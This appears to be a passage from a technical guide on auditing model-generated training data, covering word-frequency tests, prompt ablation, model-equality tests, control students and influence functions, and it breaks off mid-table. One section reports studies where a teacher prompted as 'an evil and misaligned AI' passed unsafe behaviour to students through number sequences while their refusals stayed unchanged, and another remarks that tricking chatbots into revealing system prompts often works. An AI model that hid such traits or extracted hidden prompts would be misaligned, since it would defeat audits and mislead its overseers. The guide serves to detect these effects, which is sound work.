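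In a very large dataset, even trivial differences can have high z-scores. If a word appears in 10.3% of a million responses and 10.0% of another million, z is about 7, but no user would notice the difference. An auditor can use the z-score to help decide whether a difference is real, and the ratio of the two frequencies to help decide whether it is worth fixing.

### Counting responses instead of words

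The z-score assumes that uses of a word are independent. But a response that uses a word once is likely to use it again, so uses cluster, as the swearing did in Vals AI's tests. Suppose 82 of the 120 uses in the example came from two long stories and the other 38 came from 38 different responses, while the 40 baseline uses came from 40 different responses. Each set would then have 40 responses containing the word, even though the word counts give a z-score of 6.

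An auditor can use the same formula with $y$ as the number of responses that contain the word and $n$ as the total number of responses. When the word appears in a large share of responses, the variance needs two more terms, $1/(n_A-y_A)$ and $1/(n_B-y_B)$.

Counting the responses that contain a word has a drawback. Longer responses have more chances to contain any given word, so a model that starts writing longer answers will seem to have acquired hundreds of tics. Comparing samples of equal length corrects for this. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used marker words to estimate how many papers were written with help from a language model. For the Methods sections of papers from December 2025, the estimate was 54% from whole sections and 32% from random 255-word extracts.

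Counting responses also understates a tic that appears in almost all of them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared papers on natural language processing from 2019 and 2026. The share that contained "rather than" rose from 36% to 94%, a factor of 2.6, but the average number of uses per paper rose from 0.65 to 8.0, and the rate per 1,000 words rose about sevenfold. An auditor can avoid both problems by counting the phrase in short extracts of equal length.

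### Excess vocabulary

When the data have dates or version numbers, an auditor can compare a word's frequency with its earlier trend. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) did this for millions of biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They recorded only whether each word appeared in each abstract, then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. The difference is more informative than the ratio for common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted.

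They also sorted the excess words into content words and style words. During the Covid pandemic, almost all the excess words were content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024, almost all were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. An auditor can use the same distinction to set aside words that reflect a change in the questions, but should not apply it automatically, because a tic like "goblin" is a noun and would look like a content word.

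The frequency of a word also gives a lower bound on how much of a corpus came from an unusual source. Let $p$ be the share of documents expected to contain the word, $q$ the observed share, and $\beta$ the share of documents from the unusual source. Even if every one of those documents contained the word, $q$ could be at most $(1-\beta)p+\beta$, so

$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

Holzwarth and colleagues found "these" in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word shows that a language model was involved in at least 25% of abstracts. Combining many marker words gives a tighter bound. The published version of the earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), put the share of 2024 abstracts at 13.5% or more. The newer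 method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts and 89% for full papers in December 2025.

The bound also applies to generating prompts. If 12% of the responses in a dataset contain a word that the plain teacher uses in 2% of its responses to similar questions, then something other than the plain teacher produced at least 10% of the dataset. An auditor can work this out even when nobody kept the prompts.

### Openings, formatting and sentence patterns

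The scoring formula works for anything an auditor can count, including pairs of words, the first five words of a response, bullet points and bold type. Position can matter as much as vocabulary. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the share of abstracts ending with a Korean phrase meaning "suggests" rose from 3.4% in 2019 to 20.8% in 2026. The study's largest increase was in a construction meaning "beyond a mere X", which reached 61 times its expected rate. A count of adjacent word pairs would miss that construction because the words in the middle vary.

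Formatting counts depend on how the text was stored. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, finds no em dashes in some years only because the scanning software turned them into hyphens. An auditor should check that both sets of text went through the same software before comparing their punctuation.

Search patterns for grammatical constructions return false matches, often at a higher rate in one set of texts than in the other. Zamaraeva and colleagues searched for phrases of the form "X, not Y" and had a model check samples of the matches. In the 2019 sample, 38% were real examples, compared with 94% in the 2026 sample. Correcting for the false matches changed the measured increase from fourfold to about tenfold. Boggia found a similar imbalance with an Italian detector for "not X, but Y", where 82% of the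 matches in model text were correct, compared with 17% in human text. Auditors should therefore read a sample of matches from each set and correct each rate separately.

It also helps to count related constructions together. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. An auditor who counted only "rather than" would have concluded that revision reduced the habit.

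Some patterns have no fixed words. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, to find features that make sentences hard to read, such as stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). It compared the models' chat with film subtitles, their coding sessions with posts on a technical forum, and their essays with students' essays. The nine most capable models all used more of these inanimate subjects than people did, and more pairs of words that never occurred together in the human text.

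People and models may write about different things even in the same genre. To hold the content fixed, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, then checked which features became rarer. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so we would expect some loss in any text. But text from two Llama models and an OLMo base model changed little on most measures, which suggests that the larger losses in newer models reflect those models' word choices.

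### Having a model describe the difference

Word counts give an auditor a long list to interpret. A language model can instead describe the difference between two sets of text in a sentence. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines a good description as one that lets people tell which set each of two texts came from. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 read samples from both sets and proposed 60 differences. A second model judged how well each proposal fitted individual texts, and the researchers discarded proposals that failed a statistical test at p < 0.001.

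At that level, an average of about 0.06 of the 60 proposals would pass by chance. But the test is less strict than it appears, because the samples used to generate the proposals came from the same pool as the texts used to test them. An auditor can avoid this by testing on responses that the first model never received.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a model's internal activations to find candidate differences between datasets. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. The researchers passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features were active, and compared the share of documents with each feature across datasets. This method found larger differences than language models did when asked to propose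 them, at between a half and an eighth of the cost.

One of their tests closely resembles auditing data for traces of the prompt that generated it. A model answered the same questions in different tones, and the five features that differed most matched the known tone with an average score of 0.8 out of 1. Some matches were indirect. For example, an "organized" tone appeared as a feature for moving between questions and answers in educational text. An auditor therefore still has to read the responses to learn what a feature's label refers to.

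Jiang and colleagues also searched for features that unexpectedly occur together, which could help when nobody recorded the prompt behind each response. They hid ten texts, some of them in Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 990. Their method recovered the planted combinations, while a language model that read the collection found them only on some attempts. In the training data of the open model Tülu 3, the method linked a particular format of math problem to the phrase "I hope it is correct". The method can find only what its features represent, so a plain word count is better at finding a strange new word.

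### Where the counts mislead

An auditor should score the whole vocabulary every time instead of checking only a list of suspected words. A list can confirm a tic, as OpenAI's did with "goblin", but it misses any that nobody suspected. Lists also go out of date. In the Korean abstracts, the phrase for "important role" rose from 1.1% in 2019 to 2.7% in 2024 and fell back to 1.3% by 2026, while other phrases were still spreading.

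A frequent word may be legitimate, as "frog" mostly was in OpenAI's data. Two of the researchers on the "rather than" study judged 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. They found 1.6% and 0% of the 2019 uses annoying, compared with 11.5% and 8.3% of those in a broad 2026 sample. Of the 116 uses in that sample that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both, so readers can agree that a corpus has a problem but disagree about which sentences to change.

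*Not X, but When* (2026) makes a similar comparison for "not X but Y" in Mandarin. The contrast had real substance in 63.6% of human uses and 45.9% of model uses. But the sample included only 33 human uses, so the gap is barely larger than chance could produce.

**Changes in topic.** Suppose "dragon" appears in 4% of a model's stories and 0.1% of its other responses. If stories grow from 5% to 10% of the data, the overall rate rises from 0.30% to 0.49%. With two sets of 100,000 responses, the difference has a z-score of about 7, though the word's rate has not changed within either kind of response. Comparing stories with stories removes the effect. Monroe and colleagues compared speeches on a single topic for the same reason.

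**Rare words.** Kobak and colleagues ignored words that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 abstracts. This is sensible for measuring a broad trend but risky in an audit. The z-score can also understate the evidence for words that never appear in the baseline. If a word appears in 21 responses in one set and none in another of the same size, the chance of such a one-sided split is just under one in a million, so the word should pass. With a pseudo-count of one half, though, its z-score is only 2.6. An exact test based on that probability is better for such words.

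Tests at this threshold will not flag a word that appears in only ten responses, but ten responses in which a tutor for teenagers swears could matter more than thousands of uses of "delve". Auditors also need a list of words that are unacceptable at any frequency, and should read every response that contains one.

Human baselines for word frequency can shift because people also pick up words from models. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; 2026 version) examined unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. It estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose earlier trends matched that of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than estimated 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to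 15% below the estimate, after the word became widely known as a sign of AI writing.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%.

Using recent human text as the baseline can make a model's tic look normal if people have adopted the word, or worse if they have started avoiding it. Text from before November 2022 is safer, though it becomes less comparable as topics change. An auditor looking for the effects of a generating prompt can avoid the problem by comparing the data with the same teacher's output under other prompts.

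### Why a rise does not identify its cause

A reliable increase shows that something changed, but many different changes could have caused it. The conference papers on human–computer interaction became harder to read from 2022, with more stacked nouns. ChatGPT's arrival could explain this, but so could the conference's removal of page limits in 2021.

Training can produce denser prose without any stylistic instruction. Clark and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a length penalty to train a small Qwen2.5 model to turn structured data into sentences. When the reward had no term to keep the model close to its original behavior, the model left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it practiced, and it also began to do so in similar constructions it had not practiced. An auditor who found this habit in a dataset might look for a brevity instruction in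 a prompt when the cause was a training reward.

Zamaraeva and colleagues investigated why models use "rather than" so often and found evidence for more than one cause. In two datasets rated by people, responses containing the phrase had 24% and 37% higher odds of being preferred, after allowing for length. Four open reward models also gave higher scores to sentences with a "rather than" clause than to the same sentences with another clause of equal length. Training on preferences could therefore encourage the phrase. But when the researchers had Tülu 3 write papers at three stages of its training, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before.

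The prompt used to generate a response can also affect its word frequencies. Each response in the UltraFeedback dataset was written under a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. The first effect is small. If 10% of the responses written under the helpful instruction contained "rather than", about 11.3% of the honest ones would. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they caused the difference. If the developers had used the honesty instruction mainly for one kind of question, the questions could have caused it instead.

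## Comparing data and students with and without the prompt

UltraFeedback assigned its instructions at random, which few developers do, but an auditor who can still use the teacher can run a similar experiment. In prompt ablation, the auditor regenerates the data without the prompt, or without one of its instructions, and compares the two sets of responses to see how the prompt changed the data. Training a student on each set takes much more compute, but it shows which changes carry over to the student, including any that a reader can't see in the data.

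### Choosing what to compare

The tutor prompt contained three instructions: be a cheerful tutor for teenagers, explain one step at a time, and finish with a joke. Suppose a student model trained on the teacher's output has begun to tease its users. To find the instruction responsible, the auditor can ask the teacher the same questions under six conditions, called arms: the full prompt, no prompt, a neutral prompt of the same length, and three versions of the full prompt, each with a different instruction removed.

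The auditor needs the neutral prompt because almost any change to a model's input changes some of its output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they paraphrased a sentence, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence of gender bias. They then reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice, using paraphrases that changed about as many words as the edits being tested. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect beyond that of the paraphrases. With the same method, they did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the control doesn't hide every effect.

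The auditor should also check the exact text that reached the teacher in the arm with no prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a system message containing only a space, and a standard test flagged three of them as changed, although their weights were the same. Some chat software also inserts a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, as Qwen2.5's does.

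Deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt and moves the later instructions forward. To avoid this, the auditor can replace the instruction with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

### Three instructions, eight arms

Removing one instruction at a time can give misleading results when the instructions interact. Testing every combination of the three instructions requires eight arms. The rates below are invented to illustrate an interaction.

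| Instructions in the prompt | Responses that tease the user |
|---|---|
| None (neutral text only) | 0.5% |
| Tutor persona | 1.0% |
| One step at a time | 0.5% |
| Joke | 1.0% |
| Persona and steps | 1.0% |
| Persona and joke | 4.0% |
| Steps and joke | 1.0% |
| All three | 4.0% |

Removing the persona from the full prompt lowers the rate by 3 points, and so does removing the joke. These drops total 6 points, although the full prompt raised the rate by only 3.5, because each instruction strengthens the other's effect. When used alone, each adds half a point, so the pair would give a rate of 1.5% if their effects added, or 2.0% if they multiplied, but the actual rate is 4.0%. The company could therefore keep its cheerful tutor and remove most of the increase by cutting the joke.

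Either of two instructions can also be enough to produce the full effect. Suppose the persona alone produced 4% teasing, the joke alone produced 4%, and the two together still produced 4%. Removing either one from the full prompt would then change nothing, and an auditor with only the six basic arms would wrongly conclude that neither causes teasing. The auditor could catch this mistake by also running arms with a single instruction.

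Rare habits require large samples. To tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

responses. For 1% and 0.5%, this gives about 4,700, or roughly 37,000 for all eight arms. If the instructions don't interact, the auditor can manage with a quarter as many, because each instruction is present in four arms and absent from the other four. The full number is necessary for finding an interaction of half a point, since the auditor then has to estimate a difference between two differences.

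These figures assume that the auditor already suspects teasing. Searching through 50,000 words requires a stricter threshold because it involves so many tests, and detecting the same difference in one word would then take nearly 20,000 responses per arm. The auditor can reduce that number by looking for candidate words in one part of the data and testing only those words in the rest. The auditor should also spread the responses over many questions, because answers to the same question resemble each other, so 100 of them carry less information than one answer to each of 100 questions.

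An auditor who can read the teacher's probabilities may need less data. Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities detected effects far more reliably than counting changed answers. A model that moves from 95% to 85% confidence in "yes" still answers "yes", so counting changed answers doesn't detect the shift. An auditor could similarly compare the probability of a teasing phrase in each arm at the same point in the same response, instead of waiting for the phrase to appear.

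### Tests on whole responses

Other tests compare responses as a whole, without looking for a particular habit. Most are permutation tests. If the prompt made no difference, shuffling the labels "with prompt" and "without prompt" would change nothing important. The auditor measures the difference between the two sets, shuffles the labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

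*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies a permutation test to similarity scores. It measures how similar responses to the original prompt are to each other, then compares this with how similar they are to responses to an altered prompt. If $c$ of $B$ shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$, so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. The test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores, and one odd word may barely change a score based on overall meaning.

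*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova et al., 2025) introduces Prompt Detective, a method for checking whether two services use the same system prompt. The user asks both services the same questions several times, converts each response into an embedding, and measures the cosine similarity between the two services' average embeddings. A permutation test then shuffles responses between the services separately for each question, so that differences between questions can't distort the result.

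Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used Prompt Detective to look for system prompt changes that gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models a religious or political slant. Across all experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. It worked even when the prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it. But these prompts changed the model's whole outlook, and the questions were about religion and politics. A word that appears in 1% of responses would move the average embedding much less.

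Prompt Detective can also be too sensitive for an audit. Kröger and Barkett note that Levin and colleagues could detect even spelling mistakes in a system prompt. A significant result shows that two prompts have different effects, but almost any two prompts do, so the auditor still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of responses directly. They designed their test for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. Let $k(a,b)$ be the number of positions at which two responses to the same question have the same token. The test measures

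$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ come from one source and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is large when responses match others from their own source better than they match those from the other source. With about ten responses to each of 25 questions, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. In other words, it typically detected the change about three times in four. When they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 gave output that differed from that of Meta's published weights.

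Comparing tokens by position makes the test very sensitive to how responses begin. "Water expands as it freezes" and "Well, water expands as it freezes" match at almost no position, because the extra word shifts everything after it. A rare word in the middle of a long response barely affects the score. The test would probably detect a persona that opens every answer with a greeting, but it could easily miss occasional teasing.

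Software can also cause false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model on different systems, so an auditor should generate every arm of the comparison with the same software, hardware and sampling settings. In the same paper, the test's power to detect compression stayed below 20% for smaller models.

The system prompt complicates checking a model's identity as a customer. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three calendar programs. In 15 comparisons where only the system message had changed, their test gave 1 false alarm and Model Equality Testing gave 10. This suggests that a tone instruction may change what a model writes but leave most of its tool choices unchanged. If so, comparing tool choices would be the wrong way for an auditor to look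 for a persona.

The auditor can also train a classifier to guess which arm a response came from. If it beats chance on questions not seen in training, the arms differ. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, used two kinds of classifier to tell six public models apart. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, a classifier that used only word-piece frequencies was right 49.2% of the time, and a fine-tuned language model was right 85.0% of the time. The simpler classifier is easier to interpret because its weights show which features identify each model. For Mistral, these included the marks that format headings.

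Classifier accuracy is a poor measure of rare habits. Suppose the only difference between two arms is that teasing appears in 1% of responses in one and 0.5% in the other. Even the best possible classifier would then be right 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance would take about 310,000 test responses, whereas detecting the difference by counting the responses that contain teasing would take 9,400 across the two arms.

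When a test shows that two sets of responses differ but the auditor can't say how, a language model can suggest descriptions of the difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) generates these descriptions from the responses to some questions and tests them on the responses to others. The model that judges the responses isn't told which set each one came from.

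### When a standard test gives the wrong answer

Even with thousands of responses, the auditor may have tested only one wording of each prompt. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that this can badly distort a standard test. They gave models the personas of 100 shoppers and asked whether each would buy the product that a customer described. They worded the customer's message in many ways, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

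Helm and Priebe measured false alarms by dividing the sneaker wordings into two groups and testing whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups described the same product, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a preference about 5% of the time. The sign test counts how many shoppers favor each group. With 50 shoppers, it found a preference 31–72% of the time in nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered "yes".

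The sign test assumes that the shoppers provide independent evidence, but they all read the same wordings. If $p_i$ is shopper $i$'s usual chance of saying yes, the chance with wording $j$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $u_j$ is the wording's effect on everyone and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is its effect on that shopper alone. A wording with a high $u_j$ makes all 50 shoppers keener at once, and the sign test counts this as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The false alarms arise when the two groups have different wordings, as in the experiment. In the paper's formal model, both groups have the same $u_j$, which would largely cancel out of the comparison.

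Helm and Priebe's solution is to treat the wordings, rather than the shoppers, as the units of evidence. They pair wordings from the two groups, average each pair's difference over all shoppers, and randomly flip the signs of these averages to see what differences chance alone would produce. With 50 shoppers, this test gave false alarms 2–8% of the time.

Suppose an auditor runs a prompt ablation with one version of the prompt that includes the joke instruction and one that doesn't, and asks 4,700 questions under each. All the answers under one version share the effect of its wording, so a standard test can show that the two texts have different effects, but not that the joke instruction is the reason. If rewording a prompt typically moves the teasing rate up or down by 0.2 points, the difference between the two versions has a wording error of about 0.28 points, compared with a sampling error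 of 0.18. Asking more questions would not reduce the wording error.

The auditor should therefore write several versions of the prompt and divide the questions among them. Writing them in pairs that differ only in the joke instruction removes much of the wording effect. Five pairs are too few for an exact sign-flip test to reach significance at the 5% level, because five signs can be flipped in only 32 ways and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. For the same number of responses, using more wordings is also better than repeating each one more often. With 50 shoppers and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, Helm and Priebe's test detected the difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time with 5 wordings and 20 repetitions of each, and every time with 20 wordings and 5 repetitions.

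### When nobody kept the prompt

An auditor who doesn't have the generating prompt can still test a guess at it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a method for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their system prompt. For each question, they compare the suspect's response with responses generated under the original prompt and under an unrelated prompt from the same field. If the suspect's responses are usually closer to those from the original prompt, the suspect is probably using a copy. An auditor can do the same with stored training data by generating new answers to its questions under the guessed prompt and an unrelated one.

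The method works much better on some tasks than on others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in how similar the responses were, on average. It explained 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where the teacher had to write out its reasoning, but only 1.7% for a general knowledge test. The auditor should therefore choose questions on which the two prompts produce very different answers.

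Chen and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a question scores higher for a copied prompt than for an unrelated one, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 87.6% when both services used the same model and 72.5% on average when they used different ones. Adding one sentence asking for a formal tone could defeat the method on short answers, and on one task it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 54.7%. An auditor who guesses the right task but the wrong tone might therefore reject a nearly correct prompt.

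With access to the teacher's probabilities, the auditor can compare candidate prompts directly by computing

$$L(c) = \sum_i \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_i \mid c, x_i)$$

for each candidate $c$, over the stored questions $x_i$ and responses $y_i$. On average, the true prompt scores at least as high as any other, for the same reason that an owl-loving teacher's numbers lean towards the owl prompt. The guarantee applies to the responses as the teacher wrote them, so a filter that removed some of them, or a second model that rewrote them, could change the ranking.

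Both methods need a list of candidate prompts. The auditor can first compare the stored data with the teacher's unprompted answers, describe the differences, and write a prompt that would produce them. Automated search, such as Hu, Koyejo and Potts's text optimization, can also help. Tricking a chatbot into revealing its system prompt often works on commercial services, but an auditor with a stored dataset can use this method only if a service with the same prompt is still running.

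The auditor rarely needs to recover the prompt's exact words. "Finish with a joke" and "end on a funny note" may produce responses that no test can distinguish, and the developers would know what to remove given either wording. If the teacher is no longer available, the auditor can't run an ablation and has to compare groups of responses within the dataset.

### Training a control student

At the student level, the auditor compares a student of the prompted teacher with a control student. OpenAI made a different comparison when it tracked one model's goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt.

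In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used control students to study how the amount of data affects hidden traits. Most of their experiments follow the number-sequence design described earlier. For each teacher and amount of data, they trained a control student on the same number of examples from a teacher without the trait, and applied the same filter to both datasets.

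Their adjusted score for a trait $\tau$ after training on $n$ examples is

$$\Delta_\tau(n) = s_\tau(\text{student}) - s_\tau(\text{control}),$$

where $s_\tau$ measures how strongly a model shows the trait. Subtracting the control's score removes changes that any such training would cause. This matters especially when the teacher and student are different models, because Dong and colleagues found that data from an unprompted teacher already shifted the student's preferences.

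A second measure, the localization margin, shows whether the student has acquired the teacher's trait in particular or something related to it:

$$\Gamma_\tau(n) = \Delta_\tau(n) - \max_{c \neq \tau} \Delta_c(n).$$

Here $c$ ranges over the other animals in a fixed list of 16. Suppose the student of a tiger-loving teacher scores 6 points above its control for tigers and 9 points above it for lions. The adjusted score for tigers is 6, but the margin is −3, because the preference for lions has grown more. When Dong and colleagues trained students on little data, those whose teachers loved a big cat often drifted towards lions, and those whose teachers loved dolphins drifted towards whales.

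More data made the preferences more specific. The margin was positive for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the number rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 of 16 with 100,000.

More serious traits also increased with the amount of training data. Dong and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt describing it as "an evil and misaligned AI" and trained students only on number sequences the teacher generated. They then asked the students 300 open-ended questions, and language models and people judged the answers.

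| Training data | Unsafe answers, judged by models | Unsafe answers, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The students remained about as likely as before to start their responses to harmful requests with a refusal, so an auditor who tested only refusals would have missed the change. Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss hidden traits. When the teacher wrote mathematical reasoning instead of numbers, students picked up its favorite animal but scored within one percentage point of their controls on mathematics.

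### Why a small pilot can mislead

Developers often try out a dataset by training on a small part of it. In the "evil" experiment, a pilot with 10,000 examples would have shown only about a third of the unsafe answers that appeared with 40,000. In the animal experiments, a pilot with 1,000 examples would usually have pointed to the wrong animal or to none.

Training for longer on the pilot data doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues held total training at 60,000 examples, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. Students trained on more distinct examples showed the traits more strongly. Repeating 5,000 pilot examples twelve times is therefore a poor substitute for training on 60,000 distinct ones.

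A trait can also seem absent until the dataset reaches a certain size. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, then trained a Gemma student on numbers the teacher generated. GPT was the student's most likely answer about its identity after training on 100,000 examples, but not after 50,000. At least one student of the prompted teacher and one control should therefore receive as much data as the final model will. If that is too expensive, training pairs of students on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples at least shows whether the gap between them is still growing.

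The mixture of data matters as well as its size. When one prompt gave the teacher a favorite animal and a favorite plant, students picked up the first-mentioned preference more strongly, and the other emerged only with more data. Mixing data from both orders made the two preferences more equal in strength. Deleting the first instruction in a prompt could therefore strengthen the second by moving it forward, which is another reason to replace a deleted instruction with neutral text. The effect of mixing also means that separate pilots on each part of a dataset may not predict what happens when developers combine the parts.

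### Why one student per arm is not enough

Two students can differ even if their training data are identical. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier using word-piece frequencies identified which model wrote a text 44.5% of the time, and a fine-tuned language model did so 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

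The differences were subtle, since the classifiers had learned from a million texts per model. Students that start from the same trained model probably differ less than models trained from scratch, but the order of the data and the random starting values of a LoRA adapter can still vary between fine-tuning runs. When Suzuki and colleagues changed only the starting weights, accuracy fell to 38.0% and 39.9%, which suggests the order of the data had the larger effect on word frequencies.

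An audit often looks for small differences between students. Suppose the prompted student teases users in 1.2% of responses and the control in 0.8%. With 50,000 responses from each, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap, but a different random seed in training might, and collecting more responses from the same two students can't rule that out.

The auditor needs several students per arm to distinguish a difference between arms from the variation within each arm. With three prompted students and three controls, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 0.10. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.029. Using the same set of seeds and the same question order in both arms should remove some of the random variation.

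Training four students for each of the eight arms would take 32 runs. It is more practical to compare the data from all eight arms first, then train students only for the full prompt and the version the developers intend to use instead. If the concern is a hidden trait, the arm without the suspected instruction also needs students, even if the data comparison showed no difference.

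## Tracing a habit back to the training examples that caused it

A control student can show that an instruction changed the student, but this test requires a working teacher and a suspected instruction. Sometimes the auditor has only a student that ends lease summaries with puns and the million records it was trained on. Data attribution methods use a single training run to estimate which of those records, if removed, would weaken the habit. Measuring this directly would require retraining the student a million times, leaving out a different record each time, and counting the puns after each run.

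### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from classical statistics that estimates the effect of removing a record without retraining. Let $z$ be a training record and $z'$ the behavior to explain, here a lease summary that ends in a pun. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on a record for a model with weights $\theta$. With $n$ records in the training set, removing $z$ changes the loss on the pun by about

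$$L(z', \theta_{-z}) - L(z', \theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z', \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

A positive value means that the pun becomes less likely without $z$, so $z$ supported the habit.

The last term, $\nabla L(z, \theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on the training record $z$. It measures how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and training on the record moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient is typically large when the model gave the response a low probability. The term $\nabla L(z', \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the pun. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also makes the pun more likely.

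The inverse of the Hessian $H$ sits between them. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which a change would greatly raise the loss on other records, because those records would keep the weights from moving far in those directions if $z$ were removed. The factor $1/n$ appears because each record makes up that share of the average loss.

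Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For each of the 500 most influential images, they removed the image, retrained the classifier and found that the loss changed by close to the predicted amount. But the derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom, and neither is true of a language model. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian from much smaller matrices for each layer.

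### TracIn and TRAK

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, which lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta)$. In practice, TracIn adds up this quantity over a few saved versions of the model, $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$:

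$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i).$$

Real gradients have billions of entries, but an invented model with two weights is enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the gradient for the pun is (0.6, 0.8).

| Training record | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Dot product corrected for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of ice that ends in a pun | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
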